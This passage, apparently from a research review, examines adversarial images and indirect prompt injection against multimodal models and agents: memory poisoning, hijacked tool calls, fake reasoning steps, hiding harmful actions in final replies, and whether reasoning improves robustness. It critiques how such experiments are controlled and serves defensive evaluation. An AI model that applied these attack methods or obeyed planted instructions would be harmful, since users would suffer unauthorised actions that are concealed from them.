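The first control is the unaltered image, because a success rate can be misleading without it. In Zhao and colleagues' results, projected gradient descent appeared to succeed 22.1% of the time against one robustly trained classifier, but that classifier also mislabelled 22.2% of the clean pictures, so the attack had no measurable effect. The same may be true of AttackVLM, an older method in Li and colleagues' comparison. It matched at least a quarter of the keywords on GPT-4o in 8% of cases at perturbation limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A real effect would probably have grown with the perturbation, so the 8% may only reflect words that fit both pictures.

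Tests of an agent's actions also need a clean-image control, since the agent may do what the attacker wants even without the attack. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tested whether a seller's image could plant a lasting preference in an agent's memory. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, later chose the seller's poor product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% with clean images, so the injection accounts for about 37.5 percentage points. When the same instruction was given as ordinary text, the agent chose the product in 42.5% of cases, which suggests that putting the instruction in an image made it only slightly less effective in this setting.

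A clean image can't show whether the attacker's optimisation mattered, because any disturbance might confuse the model. The second control for a perturbation is therefore random noise with the same limit and, ideally, the same average change. Visible text needs a different control. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates an injection detector, replaced the malicious line on a screen with scrambled characters, a harmless command or an empty banner of the same size and colour. The detector responded largely to the presence of dense text. It scored only 0.718 at telling malicious commands from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attack test could use the same substitutes to check whether the model follows the instruction or is only confused by a strange banner.

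The third control is the success rate on the surrogate, the model that supplied the image's gradients, measured with the same cases and criterion. If an image fails on the surrogate, its failure on other models is not evidence about transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result is convincing because every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on. Chen and colleagues' table lists success rates of zero on the target models for images optimised on three small open models, but it omits the rates on those three surrogates. Adding them would show whether the images failed to transfer or never worked.

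Finally, the target must not be used in preparing the attack. Researchers can break this rule even if they never revise an image after testing it on the target. Li and colleagues used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it gave better results on that model, 29% against 26% with the standard setting. The gain is within sampling error, but an attacker with no access to Claude could not have made that choice. Chen and colleagues' library of successful patterns raises the same concern. If it already contained lessons from attacks on GPT-5.5 or Gemini when the search on Claude began, the transferred text had benefited from the targets' replies. In a clean test, researchers would fix the surrogate, the settings, the library and the final images before sending those images to a model that had not been used in preparing any of them.

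## Whether reasoning models are harder to attack

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or calls a tool. In the experiments so far, more reasoning usually makes a model less likely to follow instructions planted in text, but does little to help a model that has misread an image. An adversarial image could trigger a tool call either by getting the model to follow a planted instruction or by making it misread the image, and researchers have rarely tested such images while varying the amount of reasoning.

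Claims about reasoning models often rest on comparing a new model with an older one. The new model also has different training, image processing and filters, any of which could explain why attacks succeed less often. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to change only how much a single model reasons.

### OpenAI's experiments with o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affected attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against those attacks. In most of the text experiments, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned for longer, and in many the success rate fell towards zero.

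In one experiment that resembled an attack on a web agent, the researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page containing the answer, into which they had inserted instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The same happened when the model received a series of web results and the last one contained the injection.

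The image results were much weaker. The researchers tested an image-accepting version of o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 perturbed photographs that another team made in 2023 to mislead Google's Bard. The perturbation limit was 16/255, the prompt included the class labels, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but the paper shows this only in a chart. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack's success rate at 46% at first and 39% at the largest amount of reasoning shown, where it had levelled off. That is about 14 fewer mistakes across the 200 photographs.

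Even this small gain may reflect a better ability to classify pictures rather than resistance to the attack, because accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose. The image experiments used special prompting, which the text experiments did not. Nobody had optimised the images against o1, so an attacker who did might have succeeded more often at every level of reasoning.

Some text attacks were exceptions too. An attacking model that reworded requests for dangerous information succeeded within a few attempts however long o1 reasoned, often by removing any sign of harmful intent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as a violation. In some arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning at first raised the attack's success rate, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated instruction. The researchers also found a prompt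 that made the model reason less, which made it easier to attack. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and a developer could detect it by looking for unusually short reasoning.

Human attackers found o1-preview hardest to break at its highest level of reasoning, but the difficulty did not rise steadily from level to level. Forty testers needed 11 attempts on average to get a prohibited reply at the lowest level, about 16 or 17 at the three middle levels, and about 23 at the highest.

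Zaremba and colleagues argue that reasoning helps a model apply its existing rules to unfamiliar cases. Someone must still have given the model a suitable rule, and the model must be able to separate instructions from data. Injection is possible because models lack that separation, and reasoning doesn't provide it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also resisted attacks better when made to reason for longer. But when the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Agents may call tools partway through their reasoning or pass their notes to other programs, so a harmful step has consequences even if the final answer is sound.

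### Better vision or better resistance

McDonald and colleagues tested five open models on the Attack-Bard photographs. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about the photographs, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. Two of the models, FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA, had image encoders that their developers had trained on perturbed images.

The drop in the table is the model's accuracy on the clean photographs minus its accuracy on the altered ones.

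| Model | Altered photos, direct answer | Altered photos, with reasoning | Drop, direct answer | Drop, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% | 31.5 points | 37.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 27.0% | 27.5% | 36.5 points | 41.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.0% | 18.0% | 44.0 points | 49.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0 points | −0.5 points |

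All five models made fewer mistakes on altered photographs when they reasoned. But in the three models with ordinary encoders, reasoning widened the gap in accuracy between clean and altered photographs, because it corrected more mistakes on the clean ones. LLaVA's accuracy on altered photographs was 55% of its accuracy on clean ones without reasoning and 54% with it. Reasoning made LLaVA a better classifier but not noticeably more resistant to the perturbation, which tests on altered photographs alone would not have shown.

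The two models with robust encoders gained about ten points from reasoning on both clean and altered photographs. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps against an attack only if the model can already make sense of the altered input, which training on similar inputs makes more likely. They report statistically significant gains on altered photographs only for these two models, but that alone is weak evidence because LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points was not far below FARE-LLaVA's 9.5. The stronger evidence is that reasoning helped all three ordinary models about five points less on altered photographs than on clean ones, while it helped both robust models at least as much.

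The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion parameters, which its developers had trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens per image significantly improved its accuracy on altered photographs only after the researchers had trained its image encoder to resist perturbations. In one example, a photograph of a weevil, the reasoning of the model with the robust encoder contained 28 mentions of the insect's distinctive snout. The original model's reasoning contained four mentions and described the snout as absent, and its answer was wrong.

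When answering directly, the models with robust encoders were less accurate on clean photographs. LLaVA classified 69.5% correctly, FARE-LLaVA 61.5% and Delta2-LLaVA 62.0%. These results concern object recognition, so they don't show that a robust encoder would stop a model from obeying a sentence printed on an invoice.

### Commercial models with reasoning on and off

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested the newly released M-Attack, the perturbation attack that uses random crops, on three reasoning models and their closest non-reasoning counterparts. They used 100 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255 for every model.

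| Model | Caption similar to the target picture | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 35% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 59% | 17% |

Reasoning made almost no difference on the caption measure. The reasoning models reproduced more of the false content on both keyword measures in all three pairs, but each difference is small enough to be chance. Reasoning models might also write longer descriptions, which would contain more keywords by accident. The Claude pair is the most informative because reasoning is a setting on that model, whereas o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways.

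Li and colleagues suggest that the models in each pair have similar vision components and reason only in text. If so, the attack has already succeeded by the time the reasoning begins.

Nie and colleagues found a similar result with newer models when they tested O-Attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More effort did not consistently reduce the attack's success. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% at high effort, and the average similarity between the model's captions and those of the target picture rose from 0.601 to 0.649. In one example, GPT-5.5 did not mention the attacker's content when it answered directly, but described the target scene when it reasoned at high effort.

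Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers no reliable defence and can make the error worse. The results support the first claim better than the second. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests a test on about 100 pictures, and with that many a six-point difference could be chance. If ten pictures began to work at high effort and four stopped working, a change at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. If six began to work and none stopped, it would occur about 3% of the time. Publishing the result for each picture would settle this.

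Extra computation can also give the attacker another component to mislead. Wu, Koh and colleagues, who altered single images on web pages, tested two kinds of agent. One reviews its own attempts, using an evaluator to judge whether they went well, and the other searches through several possible actions, using a function that scores each state. Such components are not independent checks if they rely on the same altered image. When the attacker could mislead them too, the attack's success rate rose by 15% for the reviewing agent and 20% for the searching agent, relative to the rate for agents without these components.

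### Reasoning with images and without words

Some models can crop, mark or edit a picture while they reason. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, found that using such an image tool made models harder to jailbreak. Each model first used the tool to solve a harmless visual puzzle, then received a harmful request with an adversarial image. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the jailbreak success rate over 202 requests fell from 36.1% with direct answers to 23.8% with the tool. It also fell on the other models in the main comparison, by 17% to 52% in relative terms.

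The model had used the tool on a different picture, before the harmful request arrived, so the improvement did not come from examining the adversarial image more closely. It also did not depend on what the returned picture showed. When Tian and colleagues replaced that picture with noise or a blank image, the attack success rate was still only 25.7%. When they kept an earlier exchange in text but removed the returned image, the rate rose again to between 35.6% and 38.1%. They propose that using the tool shifts the model's internal state in a direction associated with safe behaviour, and report supporting measurements on a smaller Qwen model.

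This is only indirect evidence about hijacked tool calls, where the model should carry out the user's honest request and ignore the instruction in the image. Refusing more often would not help the clerk's assistant tell whether a calendar entry came from the clerk or the scan, and it might make the assistant refuse legitimate requests. Tian and colleagues' experiment also changed what the model did before the request, so its result doesn't show that longer reasoning would have the same effect.

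Other models reason without writing their intermediate steps in words. They pass lists of numbers, called latent tokens, from one step to the next, which is faster. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with written reasoning and found that, on text, written reasoning was much more robust to attack. Adding an optimised five-token prefix to school mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2, which writes out its reasoning, from 41% to 25%, and that of CODI, a latent reasoning model built on Llama 3.2, from 56% to 4%.

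With images, both kinds of reasoning failed. The researchers used each model's gradients and a perturbation limit of only 4/255.

| Model | Reasoning | V\*, clean | V\*, attacked | MMStar, clean | MMStar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written | 42.0% | 8.7% | 56.0% | 18.3% |
| LVR | Latent | 72.0% | 0.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Monet | Latent | 70.0% | 3.3% | 59.0% | 8.7% |
| SkiLa | Latent | 73.0% | 6.3% | 55.0% | 5.0% |

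V\* and MMStar are collections of questions about pictures. Qwen2.5-VL kept slightly more of its accuracy than the three latent models built on it. But random perturbations alone reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MMStar from 56% to 30%, so general sensitivity to noise may explain much of its loss there.

Replacing the latent tokens in the image models with zeros hardly changed the models' accuracy, so they may have answered without using the latent steps. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about visual reasoning in general. Chen, Li and colleagues also did not test Qwen both with and without written reasoning, so their study compares forms of reasoning and can't show whether reasoning itself helped.

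### What reasoning can catch

One way reasoning could protect a model is by giving it a chance to notice that an instruction has nothing to do with the user's request. If a clerk asks for the total on an invoice, a model that first writes down that task has a reason to ignore an instruction to create a calendar entry. The web-page experiment with o1 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers measured only the outcomes, not their causes.

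Recognising the right rule isn't enough to protect a model. McDonald and colleagues printed an insulting sentence on a photograph, then perturbed the photograph to make the model repeat the sentence. They told the model to ignore text in the picture and started its reply with a proper description of the scene. The attack still succeeded within 300 steps on the ordinary LLaVA, though the warning made the target sentence much less probable on Delta2-LLaVA. The experiment shows that a reply can begin correctly and still end with the attacker's words, but it used models that don't reason and had only two runs per setting.

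Reasoning could also disrupt an attack that depends on the first words of the output. Many of the perturbations described earlier made a fixed string probable immediately after the user's question. A reasoning model writes something else first, and that text differs from one run to the next. If r is the reasoning and t the attacker's tool call, the probability of the call is

P(t | q, x + δ) = Σ P(r | q, x + δ) · P(t | r, q, x + δ), summed over every possible r

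Suppose an image gets the model to make the call 90% of the time when it answers directly. When the model reasons first, 80% of its reasoning texts correctly conclude that the user wants only a total, and after those it makes the call 1% of the time. After the other 20%, it still makes the call 90% of the time. The overall probability of the call is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 19%.

An attacker with access to the weights can adapt to this. Zaremba and colleagues did so with soft prompts, whose effect a perturbed image can imitate. They collected samples of the model's reasoning and optimised the prompt's vectors to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, more probable. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, but a soft prompt with enough vectors remained quite effective. This is the closest evidence on whether an image could hijack a reasoning model,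 but soft prompts are more powerful than pixels. Without a limit, their vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary token vectors, and a faint perturbation may be unable to match that.

Neither form of protection works if the model misreads the picture and detects no sign of the error. If the altered butterfly image had exactly the same representation as a photo of a real bedroom, reasoning could not tell them apart. Real perturbations leave some traces, such as visible noise, which reasoning could in principle use, but in the experiments on commercial models it did not do so reliably.

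Better reasoning can even help the attacker. The earlier estimate of a success rate of about 45% for attacks on the GPT-4V web agent assumed that the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks. If reasoning raised that share to 95% but left the misperceptions unchanged, the estimate would rise to 55%. For example, a shopping agent that mistakes a black kettle for a red one would be more likely to buy the wrong kettle if it made fewer mistakes when comparing ratings.

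A model has more evidence to reason from when another source, such as a price in the page's text, contradicts the image. But it may not act on that evidence. The agents that PriceBlind misled often mentioned the price and still chose the expensive item.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest comparison of recent models comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files, web pages and other content that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, generally, hide in its final reply that anything had gone wrong. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

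These figures can't show whether reasoning protects a model or makes it more vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, ran with reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable, ran with it on, but the two come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The organisers also left reasoning on for Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and switched it off for the other models to make the comparison fairer to those that cannot reason.

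The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks. Of the 2,449 tried on both versions of Kimi K2, 30% worked on the version with reasoning and 35% on the version without it. The real difference may be larger, because participants had developed some of the replayed attacks against the reasoning version and none against the version without reasoning. But Kimi K2 doesn't accept images, so the result applies only to text. Dziemian and colleagues call the result suggestive and plan to test more models with and without reasoning.

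Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. The most successful strategy was to include fake reasoning steps, written as though the model had already considered and approved the action. It worked in 4.3% of nearly 14,000 uses. Most of the models had reasoning switched off, so it's unclear whether the strategy would work as well on a model that writes its own reasoning.

Eight of the 41 scenarios tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots, with the attacker's text in places such as sidebars and advertisements. Attacks in these scenarios succeeded 1.1% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both about twice their rates with text-based tools. But across all the models, attacks succeeded less often on screenshots than on text-based tools (3.1% against 4.8%). The tasks differed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of putting the instruction in an image.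 The participants controlled the text on the page, and nobody tested perturbations.

The 0.5% success rate also understates the risk, because it is a share of all attempts, including early ones that participants never submitted for judging. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. The 47% success rate for printed text on Claude Opus 4.7 is also the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, so it is more comparable to the 35% than to the 0.5%.

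The replays also showed that an attack's transfer depends strongly on the model used to develop it. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks developed on Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the easier targets, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. An attacker who can query a resistant model may therefore get text that works on many others. This could help explain why text optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 transferred to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although participants in the competition could also adapt ideas that had worked on one model to another.

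### Other changes between generations

Newer models can resist old attacks for reasons other than their ability to reason. In the replays, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap arises because participants had attacked only the older model. But the selection included at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks (14%) were made against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks can't explain the whole 29-point gap, so Gemini 3 Pro is probably more resistant. The test doesn't show whether that is due to its reasoning, training against injected instructions or something else.

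General ability doesn't explain resistance well either. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with its score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its ability does.

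Image processing is another possible cause. Written injections can fail when an image is resized, so a change in how a product resizes uploads could make it look more resistant even if the model's reasoning stayed the same. A filter that blocks suspicious images would have the same effect.

M-Attack succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that newer models are not always harder to attack. A model that has become better at resisting written instructions may still misread a perturbed photograph.

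Developers often report results on prompt injection in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A low attack success rate there applies to images only if the developer put the injections in images. It also matters whether reasoning was on, whether the attacker could revise the injection after seeing the model's replies, and how many attempts the attacker had.
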